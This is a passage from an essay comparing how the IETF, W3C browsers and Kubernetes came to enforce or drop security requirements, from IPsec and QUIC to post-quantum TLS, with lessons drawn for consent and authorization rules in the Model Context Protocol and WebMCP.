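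Finally, someone has to refuse products that lack the feature. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that refusing early means losing access to everyone who hasn't adopted the feature yet. In the example, an AI application that refused unprotected servers would lose 917 of 1,000 servers while the feature was optional. Few companies could accept that loss unless server makers needed them badly enough to comply. Credit card companies had this kind of power over online merchants and required them to use encrypted web connections, but they didn't have it over the rest of the web. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for encrypted sites, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

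## Requirements written into the protocol: the IETF record

At its April 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, the IETF had to decide whether its standards should support "export grade" encryption, the weakened encryption that US law then let companies sell abroad. The participants agreed overwhelmingly that standards should use the best security available, regardless of national policies. Over the next few years the IETF extended this decision, known as the Danvers Doctrine, to all of its protocols. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) made it formal policy.

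The policy makes security mandatory to implement but lets whoever runs the software turn it off. Schiller accepted that some networks are already protected and that encryption could slow them down for no benefit, but nobody can turn on a feature that a product doesn't contain. Different protocols need different kinds of protection. In a system that opens and closes a building's heating vents, nobody needs to hide the commands, but the system has to check who sent them, or an intruder could set the temperature.

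Engineers who wanted to leave security out often said that their protocol would run only on private networks. Schiller replied that such protocols had often ended up on the open internet, and that by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to fix them. The IETF's *Security Mechanisms for the Internet* (2003) points out that careful programming doesn't help if the weakness is in the protocol itself. MCP has spread the way Schiller described, from Anthropic's own teams to the public internet.

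Schiller's view is hard to reconcile with Thaler and Aboba's later finding that a protocol can succeed first and repair its security afterwards. But Thaler and Aboba were asking whether the protocol survives, while Schiller was worried about the people attacked before the repair.

The policy calls for "appropriate" strong security, and working groups still have to argue about what is appropriate.

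### IPsec became a recommendation

Engineers designed IPv6 in the 1990s to replace IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that was running out of addresses. They required every IPv6 device to include IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates individual packets. In principle, any two machines could then protect everything they sent each other, whatever the application.

To use IPsec, both machines need matching secret keys, which a companion protocol called IKE negotiates automatically. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006), the official list of requirements, only recommended IKE, even though the IPsec standard it relied on effectively required it. Without IKE, an administrator has to enter the keys by hand on both machines, which can work between two offices of one company but not between strangers.

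Many manufacturers sold IPv6 devices without IPsec for years. The IETF doesn't certify products, so it couldn't stop them. When engineers discussed the problem in 2010, one wanted to keep the MUST but exempt devices too small to run IPsec. Another replied that a requirement with that kind of exception is, by definition, a SHOULD.

In *IPv6 Node Requirements*, Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten (2011) made IPsec a SHOULD. They noted that applications had other ways to protect themselves, such as TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, and that no single approach suited every environment. Some devices, such as sensors, also had too little computing power for the full design. A 2019 revision kept the SHOULD.

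The change probably did users little harm. In a 2015 post to a network operators' mailing list, Beckman claimed that the vast majority of IPv6 devices did include IPsec. Most of them rarely used it, however. IPsec mainly connects company networks and remote workers, and most other traffic relies on TLS. The original rule required devices only to implement IPsec, not to use it, so dropping the rule did not change existing connections.

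### Why QUIC needs encryption and IPv6 doesn't

IPv6 works without IPsec because IPsec is a separate layer. An IPv6 packet starts with a header that contains the addresses and a field identifying what comes next. If the sender uses IPsec, that field identifies an IPsec header followed by encrypted data; otherwise, it identifies the ordinary contents. Both are complete packets that routers can forward. The receiver accepts the unencrypted one unless its administrator has set a rule against it.

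QUIC is a newer protocol that splits data into packets, resends any that go missing and keeps a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver. Google developed it for its own services and brought it to the IETF, which published its version in 2021. One of the documents, RFC 9001, builds TLS into QUIC. A connection runs as follows:

1. The client sends a packet containing the opening message of a TLS handshake. The message includes QUIC's own settings, such as how much data the client will accept.
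2. The server replies with its half of the handshake and its own settings. Both sides use the handshake to calculate shared keys.
3. The application's data then travels in packets encrypted with those keys. The sender masks even the packet numbers, and the receiver discards any packet that fails an authenticity check.

Without TLS, the two sides of a QUIC connection would have no handshake, no way to exchange settings and no valid format for their data. A product that left out TLS couldn't communicate with any standard QUIC product. Anyone watching the network can still calculate the keys for the first packets, but those packets contain only the start of the handshake.

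QUIC's designers chose this dependence, and other engineers could partly undo it. Nick Banks of Microsoft drafted an option that would let two consenting machines in a data center stop encrypting after the handshake, but the IETF never adopted it.

The designers encrypted most of the header partly for privacy and partly to stop network equipment from depending on its contents. In 2016 Google's engineers changed one bit in a part of the header that was still readable, and users behind one brand of firewall began losing packets because its makers had relied on the old value. With most of the header encrypted, browser and server companies can change the protocol without waiting for equipment makers.

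Network operators objected because they used readable headers to diagnose slow connections. The working group gave them one readable bit, called the spin bit, which flips once per round trip and so reveals the delay. The spin bit is optional, and products that use it must turn it off for a random sample of at least one in sixteen connections or network paths, so that people who disable it don't stand out.

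All major browsers support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. HTTP/3 runs only over QUIC, so anyone who uses it also gets QUIC's encryption.

MCP's authorization is more like IPsec. A server that doesn't require an access token can still list its tools and answer calls, so nothing breaks when a developer leaves authorization out. The maintainers could make calls depend on authorization, for example by putting information that every call needs inside the token. But this would break many existing servers, including simple ones that have no need for tokens. QUIC's designers had far fewer outside products to avoid breaking.

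### HTTP/2 and WebRTC

In 2013, two IETF working groups that included browser makers argued about whether new web protocols should require encryption. One was developing HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, and the other WebRTC, which lets web pages make voice and video calls without a plug-in. That summer, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by US and British intelligence agencies. The IETF responded in 2014 with a policy that treats pervasive monitoring as an attack, which protocol designers should counter where possible.

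HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, a Google protocol that already ran only over TLS. Nottingham, who chaired the HTTP working group, gave a practical reason for this. A new version of HTTP is hard to introduce if equipment between the browser and the server doesn't recognize it, and encryption hides the new version from that equipment.

Nottingham (2013) proposed in November that, on the open web, browsers should use HTTP/2 only for encrypted `https` addresses. The main alternative was to encrypt connections to ordinary `http` addresses as well, but without checking the server's identity. Critics said this would confuse people about how secure they were and discourage sites from adopting full encryption. Nottingham also reported the argument that the group could start with the strict rule and add the weaker method later, but might not be able to do the reverse.

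The strict rule never made it into the standard. According to Nottingham's *Shepherd writeup*, a summary for the IETF's leadership, opponents complained about the cost and administration of certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) and the work of converting sites to `https`. Their most effective argument was based on the group's charter, which predated the Snowden leaks and called for a protocol that served "common existing deployments of HTTP". The group accepted that sites unable to use encryption shouldn't have to stay on the old version.

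Daniel Stenberg, who develops the download tool curl, listed the objections in order of importance in *tls in http2* (2015). The first was the wish to inspect traffic, for instance in schools and prisons or for virus scanning. The second was that small devices, such as printers and fridges, would struggle with the computing or with renewing certificates. Stenberg gave less weight to the price of certificates, since some were already free or nearly free.

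The final text covers both encrypted and unencrypted HTTP/2, and sets strict rules for encrypted connections, including the use of TLS 1.2 or later. But the developers of Firefox and Chrome said they would support only encrypted HTTP/2, and no major browser has ever supported the unencrypted version. Websites therefore had to encrypt to get the extra speed. When a developer complained in 2016 about this de facto requirement, Nottingham replied that the group had decided not to require TLS and that the complaint wasn't relevant to its current work.

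Unencrypted HTTP/2 is still used, mostly between programs inside data centers. The IETF's 2022 revision of the standard dropped the method for upgrading an HTTP/1.1 connection to unencrypted HTTP/2 because hardly anyone had deployed it.

The WebRTC security standard, by contrast, forbids unencrypted audio and video (RFC 8827, by Eric Rescorla). The fiercest argument was about who should be able to see the keys. One method, SDES, puts the media key in the messages that set up a call, so the website relaying these messages can read the key, and so can anyone who obtains the site's logs. Existing internet telephone equipment used SDES, which gave companies that wanted to connect to that equipment a reason to keep the method. In the rival method, DTLS-SRTP, the two browsers negotiate the key directly and the setup messages contain only a fingerprint of each browser's certificate.

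At a meeting in Berlin in 2013, the working group chose DTLS-SRTP and prohibited SDES. Chrome had supported both and removed SDES only in 2022, a year after the IETF published RFC 8827. By then, browsers had been encrypting calls for years. A dishonest website can still swap the fingerprints and place itself between the callers, and group calls usually pass through a provider's server that can decrypt them.

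Browser makers favored encryption in both groups, so their preferences don't explain the difference. HTTP had an enormous number of existing sites, devices and proxies, while browser calling was new. A telephone company could also pay for a gateway between WebRTC and its old equipment, but no one was going to install a gateway for every printer that used HTTP.

### TLS 1.3 and the data centers

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed static RSA key exchange. In this method, the browser picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. The server may keep the same key for years, so someone who records its traffic and later steals the matching private key can read all of it. TLS 1.3 has both sides create temporary keys for each connection instead. If both sides delete the temporary keys afterwards, a stolen private key can't be used to decrypt old recordings, a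 property called forward secrecy.

Banks and other data-center operators depended on static RSA, the older key-exchange method in TLS. They copied internal traffic to monitoring machines that held the servers' private keys, which let them investigate fraud and network faults without touching the servers. In September 2016 a US financial industry group asked the TLS working group to keep static RSA. The working group had decided two years earlier to remove it, and leading participants told the banks that their request came too late and would make the internet less secure.

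Two compromise proposals followed. A 2017 draft described how a server could reuse one key across many connections and share it with monitoring machines. A 2018 draft would have required the client to agree to the monitoring. Neither won consensus. Opponents argued that nobody could confine the technique to data centers and that governments might order public websites to use it. Schiller had given much the same answer to people who wanted to leave security out on private networks.

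ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, then published its own variant in late 2018, called Enterprise TLS. In this variant, the server reuses one key across connections and gives a copy to the monitoring machines. An ordinary browser can connect without changes, because a single connection doesn't show whether the server's key is new. The IETF objected to the name, and in 2019 ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security. A foundation that owns a protocol's trademark would have a stronger position in such a dispute.

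ETSI's variant had little effect on the public web, where browsers and sites follow the IETF's standard. But going to a friendlier standards body got operators what they wanted within their own networks, where they don't need anyone else to trust the variant. Outsiders can't easily count how many operators use it there.

The case also shows that a standard can be strict without being enforceable. A browser can refuse static RSA because the server has to request it openly, but it can't check that the server has deleted its temporary keys. MCP clients likewise can't check servers' audit logs.

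The TLS working group did make compromises elsewhere to help adoption. Some existing network equipment blocked TLS 1.3 connections, so the designers made them look like TLS 1.2, which did not weaken security. They also added an optional mode in which a returning browser sends data before the handshake finishes. This saves time, but an attacker can resend the early data, and it lacks full forward secrecy. Large web companies wanted the speed, so the group accepted the weaker protection and added warnings about it.

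### The dispute over post-quantum key exchange

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that TLS uses to agree on keys. Nobody is known to have built one, but attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a replacement called ML-KEM. Browsers mostly use it in a hybrid with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both. The TLS working group has spent more than a year arguing about whether to also publish a version that uses ML-KEM alone.

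The hybrid has gone much more smoothly. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved three combinations in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026). According to an earlier IESG notice, the main controversy was over which ones to recommend. Chrome, Edge and recent versions of Firefox now offer a hybrid on every encrypted web connection. Antipov's *ML-KEM* cites Cloudflare data from late 2026 showing that up to two-thirds of human traffic on the company's network uses it.

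Opponents of standalone ML-KEM, led by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, argue that it gives up a second layer of defense for little benefit. Bernstein's (2026) *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* argues that the draft creates security risks and conflicts with the IETF's policy on pervasive monitoring, and discusses the influence of the US National Security Agency (NSA) on post-quantum cryptography. In a message to the working group, Bernstein called the risk frivolous because adding an elliptic curve has "negligible extra cost". In the most common hybrid, the elliptic-curve key adds only 32 bytes to an ML-KEM key of 1,184 bytes, an increase of less than 3%.

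In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, another post-quantum scheme then under consideration at NIST, in about an hour. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had paired it with an elliptic curve, so the break didn't expose those connections. ML-KEM rests on different mathematics and has had far more scrutiny, and nobody has shown that it is weak. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, still preferred hybrids until a quantum computer can fully break the older algorithm in the pair.

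Supporters want standalone ML-KEM for simplicity and for government rules that call for it. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that products already implement it and that the standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi want a stable document to cite. The regulatory argument is limited, because NIST's final transition plan deprecates the older algorithms after 2030 but keeps a route for hybrids to gain approval (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The pressure for standalone ML-KEM comes from narrower rules, such as the NSA's requirements for national security systems.

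The two sides also disagree about who should protect ordinary users. In an exchange that Stainton quotes, Jacob Appelbaum argued that users shouldn't have to take special steps to avoid the riskier option. John Mattsson replied that the IETF's recommendations and the default settings in software libraries protect these users, and that small devices are unlikely to use hybrids. Mattsson would already prefer standalone ML-KEM to a standalone elliptic curve in some cases. Bernstein nevertheless lists Mattsson among 22 people who objected to the draft in February 2026, so not every objector wanted to prohibit the option.

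The working group held three last calls, the final rounds of comment before a draft leaves the group. The first, in late 2025, ended without consensus to publish. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew, an opponent of the draft, put the second at 22 to 21 against publication and complained that the chairs never released a count. The third ended in July 2026 with a majority in favor. The chairs declared rough consensus, estimating support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, co-chair Joseph Salowey declined to release any further analysis, which invites the suspicion that the chairs chose whom to count.

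Bernstein also appealed repeatedly. In its first response, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no process failures by the security directors and declined to rule directly on the adoption. The Internet Architecture Board denied the latest appeal in June 2026.

By November 2026 the draft had passed the IESG and was waiting for an editor. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) presents it as an informational document rather than a standard. The registry of TLS options will list standalone ML-KEM with an N in the "Recommended" column, meaning that the IETF has made no statement about whether it is suitable. The most widely used hybrid has a Y. Some participants had wanted a D, for "discouraged", but IETF meeting slides with the same title included the objection that this would put ML-KEM in the same class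 as long-broken ciphers.

The cryptographer Tanja Lange, another opponent, fears that readers will take any RFC as an endorsement. The history of IPv6 supports her concern. Manufacturers and government buyers consulted the lists of IPv6 requirements even though those lists were only informational too.

### Does the IETF drop security to win adoption?

The six cases don't support the claim that the IETF reliably does this.

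| Case | Main pressure against the requirement | Final text | Result in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec in IPv6 | Small devices and rival security methods | Lowered from required to recommended | Mostly used for private links |
| HTTP/2 encryption | Existing sites, devices and traffic inspection | Optional | Required in practice by browsers |
| WebRTC encryption | Existing telephone equipment | Mandatory to use | Standard in browsers |
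| QUIC encryption | Network operators' diagnostics | Mandatory to use | Standard in HTTP/3 |
| Forward secrecy in TLS 1.3 | Data-center monitoring | Static RSA removed | Standard on the web, with an ETSI variant for private networks |
| Post-quantum hybrids in TLS | Government profiles and small devices | Recommended, with a standalone option | Offered by default in major browsers |

IPsec is the only case in which the IETF weakened an existing requirement, partly to make IPv6 practical on more devices. HTTP/2 fits the claim less well because HTTP had never required encryption. WebRTC, QUIC and TLS 1.3 contradict it. The post-quantum dispute offers mixed evidence because the IETF recommends the safer option but is also publishing the riskier one.

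A better explanation is that the IETF keeps a security requirement when the companies that have to implement it want it. Browser makers wanted encryption in WebRTC, QUIC and TLS 1.3, and they supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections even though the specification didn't require encryption. No comparable group of companies was willing to refuse connections that lacked IPsec. This suggests poor prospects for requiring audit logs in MCP, because the logs mostly benefit people other than the companies that would build them. Authorization has better prospects, since a company that runs a server has its own reasons to control access to its data.

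This sample is biased, however. These cases are well known because people fought over them, so the sample leaves out requirements that everyone accepted and protections that nobody proposed. It also includes no protocol that failed because its security was too burdensome, since few people remember those. Strict requirements may therefore look more compatible with success than they are. Most of the decisions to keep or add encryption also came after the Snowden leaks, when support for it was unusually strong.

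Less famous cases could easily change the balance. OAuth 2.0, for example, dropped the signatures that its predecessor had used. In 2002, the year of Schiller's policy, the IETF published a standard for encrypting email between servers that forbids public mail servers from requiring encryption for incoming mail. Paul Hoffman, who wrote it, explained that such a requirement would damage the interoperability of email. Six chosen cases are enough to refute "reliably", but they can't show how often the IETF gives way on security requirements. That would require comparing the requirements in the first draft and final text of every protocol the IETF standardized in a given period.

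## Requirements enforced by dominant software: the W3C and the browsers

The IETF's HTTP/2 standard allowed unencrypted connections, but websites had to encrypt to use it because browser makers wouldn't support it any other way. The companies behind Chrome, Safari and Firefox are gatekeepers because so many people use their software that others have to meet its conditions to reach users. The W3C doesn't contact site owners who ignore its standards, but if Chrome stops loading a site, visitors complain the same day.

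This only works for conditions that a browser can check, and only if browser makers are willing to turn sites away.

### Secure contexts

Since the mid-2010s, most browsers have let a website use a visitor's camera or location only over an encrypted connection. W3C's *Secure Contexts* (2023) sets out the rule. A secure context is, roughly, a page that arrived over an encrypted connection from a server whose identity the browser has verified. On any other page, the browser hides the restricted features from the page's code or returns an error. The rule is needed because anyone who controls part of the network, such as the owner of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, can insert code into an unencrypted page. If a user lets such a page use the camera, the attacker can use it too.

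Chrome's security team asked other browser makers to limit "particularly powerful" new features to secure pages (Chromium's *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features*). The W3C turned this idea into a rule that anyone writing another specification can apply to a feature by adding the label `[SecureContext]`.

Chrome at first checked only whether the code using a restricted cryptography feature had arrived securely, which was easy to evade. Netflix and others put an encrypted frame inside an unencrypted page, and the frame used the feature and passed the results to the page. Browsers now also check every page that encloses the frame.

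Features that sites already used were harder to restrict. The W3C recommended that browser makers announce a date, warn developers and then switch the feature off for unencrypted pages. Chrome did this for the camera and microphone in version 47 and for location in version 50, according to MDN's *Features restricted to secure contexts*. Chromium's *Deprecating Powerful Features on Insecure Origins* says Google didn't drop unencrypted pages altogether because millions of sites still had no encrypted version. In 2018, Mozilla announced in *Secure Contexts Everywhere* that the rule would cover all new web features in Firefox, even harmless ones.

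In 2015, Chrome loaded 30% to 45% of pages over encrypted connections, depending on the operating system. By 2020 the figure was 95% to 99%, and it has barely changed since, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Secure contexts can't explain most of this increase, because most pages never use a camera or location. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began giving away certificates in late 2015, and in 2018 Chrome started labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure". I think free certificates probably did more than any restriction, and they also let sites meet the restrictions without paying for a certificate, though their relative effect would be hard to prove either way.

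Google tackled the remaining few percent only recently. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gave a year's notice that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in October 2026 that this applies to all users by default. Users can still click through the warning.

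The W3C document itself is still a draft, at least one stage short of a finished standard. Browser makers enforced it anyway.

### Certificate Transparency

A browser checks that it has reached the right site using a certificate issued by a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to vouch for sites' identities. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Someone then used it to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate because it was technically valid, and Google had no routine way to find out that it existed.

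Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response, and the IETF published it as an experimental specification in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a copy to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority passes the timestamps on with the certificate, and the browser checks them when it connects.
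4. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

The logs are built so that outsiders can detect it if an operator alters or deletes an entry.

Authorities had no formal duty to use the logs until Google created one, in stages listed in Google's *Certificate Transparency*. From January 2015, Chrome withheld special status from unlogged premium certificates but showed visitors no warning. From June 2016, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. That October, Google said it wanted to extend the rule to all authorities, and it later moved the timeline to suit other browsers. The final rule covers every certificate dated after 30 April 2018 from a publicly trusted authority. If one arrives without the log information, Chrome blocks the connection (Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*).

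Hardenize's *Certificate transparency policies diverge with Apple's update* (2021) concluded that Chrome's market share alone made logging "effectively required" for all website certificates. Apple added its own requirement in October 2018. Mozilla did not follow until February 2025, when site owners had little left to change. Keeler (2025) told them in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox too.

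The rule succeeded partly because site owners had almost nothing to do. Certificate authorities did the work, and any that refused would have been selling certificates that didn't work in Chrome. The rule also exempted private networks. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government guidance document, assured federal agencies that it wouldn't affect their internal, locally trusted certificates.

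Browser makers also decided which version of the standard is used in practice. The IETF has replaced the original specification with a second version, but browsers still follow the first, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.

MCP clients can't check servers' audit logs, but Certificate Transparency suggests a way around this. A browser checks a signed receipt instead of looking inside the certificate log. An MCP host could ask for the same kind of receipt to show that a server's tool definitions appear in a public log. Tool calls would be harder to verify this way, because they are often private and a receipt for one call doesn't prove that the server recorded the others.

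### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a one-line message, `DNT: 1`, that a browser sent to every site to signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. Each site's operator decided how to respond, and the browser couldn't tell whether the operator had complied.

The W3C set up a working group in 2011 to agree on what the signal meant. Privacy advocates wanted the signal to stop companies from collecting records of what people did across sites. The advertising industry was willing to stop using those records to target ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Under the industry's reading, a company could honor the signal and still know which sites a person had visited.

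In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The group's draft required the signal to reflect the user's own choice, and advertisers had been prepared to accept it partly because few people would turn it on. The main US industry alliance told its members they could ignore signals set by default. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, changed the Apache web server to discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10, but Apache's developers later removed the change.

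Turning encryption on by default makes it stronger, because it protects users whether or not anyone else approves. Do Not Track, however, worked only if the companies receiving the signal were willing to honor it, and they lost that willingness when it was turned on for everyone.

The privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer left the group in July 2013, and the industry alliance left in September. Microsoft dropped its default in 2015. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign of planned support, and published the text as a note instead of a standard.

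Apple and Mozilla then made their browsers block many of the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between sites, a measure they could enforce without the advertisers' cooperation. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, planned to phase out these cookies in Chrome but later dropped the plan.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) let a web page play copy-protected video, such as a Netflix film, without a separate plug-in. The page's code carries messages between the streaming service and a decryption module in the browser. The W3C standardized the messages but allowed the module's workings to stay secret.

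The secrecy was a problem for security researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids breaking copy protection, often even for legal purposes, so researchers who found a dangerous flaw in a decryption module could be sued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed that members get their standard in exchange for promising not to use such laws against people who broke no other law. This would protect security researchers and developers who adapt video for disabled viewers, among others.

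The members couldn't agree on this. In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, as director, approved EME without the promise. The EFF appealed, and enough members backed the appeal to force a vote. In September, 108 members voted to publish, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME on 18 September and the EFF resigned the same day.

Berners-Lee mainly argued that copy protection would continue whatever the W3C did. Without a standard, viewers would go back to plug-ins or move to closed apps, which offered less privacy and security than a browser. The W3C's leaders also encouraged companies to adopt voluntary rules for handling reports of flaws, and said that changing the law was a job for legislators.

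The factual part of this is hard to dispute. All the major browsers already supported EME by 2017, so the W3C couldn't stop anyone from using it. But the companies had spent years seeking the W3C's approval, which suggests they valued it, and the W3C got no legal protection for researchers in return.

Browser makers did attach a condition to EME. Chrome 58 limited it to secure contexts, which software can enforce by checking whether a page is encrypted. Software couldn't have enforced a film studio's promise not to sue, and the companies that would have had to make that promise were among those voting on it.

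### What MCP hosts and directories demand

In MCP, the host is in the browser's position. Its developers could program it to reject any server that has no valid signature or doesn't ask for an access token. Today, that would block most of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found, because they don't use OAuth. Some of those servers offer only public information and may not need OAuth.

The clearest consent rule in MCP applies to hosts. Some hosts let users install a local server, one that runs on their own computer, by clicking a link. The link can contain any command, and a carelessly built host will run it without showing it to the user. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed a fix, SEP-1024, which now has final status. Before running the command, the host MUST display it in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for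 the user to approve or cancel.

Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two widely used code editors, already showed such a dialog, so SEP-1024 codified what leading hosts were doing. The Model Context Protocol's current security guidance keeps the MUST, but running the server in a sandbox, which would limit the damage from a bad decision, is only a SHOULD.

SEP-1024 is useful but narrow. Someone who pastes a command into a settings file by hand gets no dialog. Users who do get one often learn little from the exact command, because a line such as `npx file-store-server` just tells the computer to fetch a program by name and run it. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve malicious commands.

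Nobody can refuse a host that skips the dialog, either. A server can't detect what was on the user's screen, and the proposal came with no reference implementation.

Hosts have more influence over servers through their directories, the lists from which users choose what to connect. Anthropic's 2025 directory rules required remote servers that need a login to use OAuth, and required labels showing which tools only read data and which can destroy it. OpenAI asked for similar labels when it opened ChatGPT's directory to outside developers that December. Both companies let users connect to unlisted servers, so a server that fails the review mainly loses publicity.

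Microsoft announced much stricter provenance requirements for MCP servers than the official MCP registry has. In May 2025 it said that to appear in Windows' own registry, servers would need signed code and tool definitions that can't change while running. The official registry, which opened as a preview that September, checks that publishers control the account or domain in the server's name and leaves code scanning to others.

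These rules come from individual companies and the registry's operators, and no MCP text requires a host to reject a server that breaks them. Google (2026) warns people who build browser agents that it may also update the Chrome Web Store's policies to cover agents, which would give it power over any agent that runs as a Chrome extension.

### WebMCP

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent through the browser, so an agent on a travel site could call a booking function instead of clicking through forms. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and what it publishes isn't a W3C standard.

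WebMCP requires secure contexts. The draft puts the `[SecureContext]` label on the whole interface, and Searchfox, a search tool for Firefox's code, lists a browser test for the requirement. Browser makers had to phase in this rule slowly for cameras, but it is now routine for new features.

The draft doesn't require user consent. It contains a function for asking the user a question during a task, but in April 2026 the instructions for browsers still read "TODO: fill this out". In October, Google (2026) described a confirmation dialog as something that a site "can include" for sensitive actions such as purchases. Sites can also mark a tool as consequential, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first (Google, 2026). Chrome's launch plan says that agents should get consent before passing on sensitive information, but leaves this to the agents (Chromium).

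The minutes of a May meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), record some of the reasons. Victor Huang objected that pushing developers to involve the user would force a particular design on them. Johann Hofmann wanted simpler agents, built by developers without a large company's resources, to be able to comply. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla wanted a guarantee that users would always see a request for their input, and worried that abusive sites would bombard them with requests. In December, the group had discussed how to avoid asking people twice about the same action (W3C, 2025).

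These are fair concerns, but consent is easier to enforce here than in MCP generally. When the agent is part of the browser, every tool call passes through the browser, which could ask the user before running any tool that isn't marked read-only. However, the site supplies the mark, so a dishonest shop could label a purchase as read-only.

Chrome may also ship WebMCP before the group settles the question. Its plan includes a public trial in versions 149 to 156 and an estimated launch in version 157. The plan lists no signal of support from Mozilla or from Apple's browser engine. According to the minutes of 20 August, the W3C's architecture and privacy reviewers hadn't delivered their conclusions, and the threat model was still a draft. Farolino (2026) reported that some of the architecture reviewers were still asking why agents need a separate interface at all. The W3C doesn't require these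 reviews at this stage, but the community group asked for them. In June, members discussed moving the work to a formal working group, where each W3C member would have one vote (W3C, 2026).

If thousands of sites build tools for Chrome first, a consent rule that arrives later will have to work with all of them.

### Gatekeepers and neutrality

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide which servers their hosts will accept, developers will again depend on a competitor, which giving MCP to a foundation was meant to prevent. Small developers also have even less say in a company's directory rules than in the MCP specification.

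The web offers good reasons to worry about requirements enforced by dominant software. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting a common type of certificate authority key, as part of the move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Affected sites have a little over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Google made this decision, though it may well be the right one. For several years Chrome also required every new certificate to appear in at least one log that Google ran. When Google planned to remove advertisers' cookies, the UK's competition regulator intervened because the change might have favored Google's advertising business.

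The usual defense is that a browser should serve its user. A 2025 draft from the W3C's architecture group takes this position, putting users' interests above those of site owners, advertisers and platforms (CADE's *The W3C Technical Architecture Group publishes draft Group Note*). On that view, a browser should refuse unsafe pages, and a host should refuse unsafe servers. But host makers also sell their own services, so a competitor whose server is rejected can't easily tell whether the host maker was protecting users or its own business.

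I think how the rule is written matters more than who enforces it. Secure contexts did little damage to neutrality because the test was public, it applied to Google's sites too, several browser makers adopted it, and anyone could pass with a free certificate. A directory review by one company's staff has few of these protections. MCP's maintainers could provide some of them by specifying exactly what makes a signature on a tool definition valid, so that all hosts could apply the same test and a rejected developer could check the result.

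The W3C's Do Not Track group had a neutral process but no way to make websites comply, and it left users with a signal that most sites ignored.

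## Requirements carried by default settings and conformance tests: Kubernetes

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, has more leverage over vendors than the W3C had over websites, because it decides which products may use the Kubernetes name. It has used that leverage almost entirely to make applications run the same way on every vendor's version, rather than to make those versions secure. Their security depends mostly on default settings, which installation tools and cloud companies set.

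Kubernetes runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. An administrator describes what should be running, and Kubernetes assigns the work to machines, restarts whatever crashes and adds copies when demand rises.

### How access control became the default

A new Kubernetes feature starts in alpha, where it is off by default and its developers may drop it at any time. In beta, it has had more testing and is usually on by default, although new beta APIs have been off by default since version 1.24, released in 2022. Once a feature is stable, the project commits to supporting it.

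However, a cluster can contain a security feature, such as role-based access control (RBAC), without using it. With RBAC, an administrator defines roles, such as one that can read a team's applications but not delete them, and assigns them to people and programs. A role limits what its holder can do in a cluster, roughly as an authorization scope limits what an access token can be used for.

In Kubernetes 1.0, changing anyone's permissions meant editing a file on the server and restarting the server. RBAC grew out of OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial product based on Kubernetes. The project's installer, kubeadm, began turning RBAC on in version 1.6, and Google's hosted service switched off the older, looser system for new clusters from version 1.8. RBAC is the norm because installers and cloud companies select it, but the core server program still approves any request from a logged-in user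 if no authorization method is specified.

| Version | Released | Role-based access control | Control over pod settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2015 | Not yet available | One experimental plug-in |
| 1.3 | July 2016 | Alpha | Pod Security Policy first usable |
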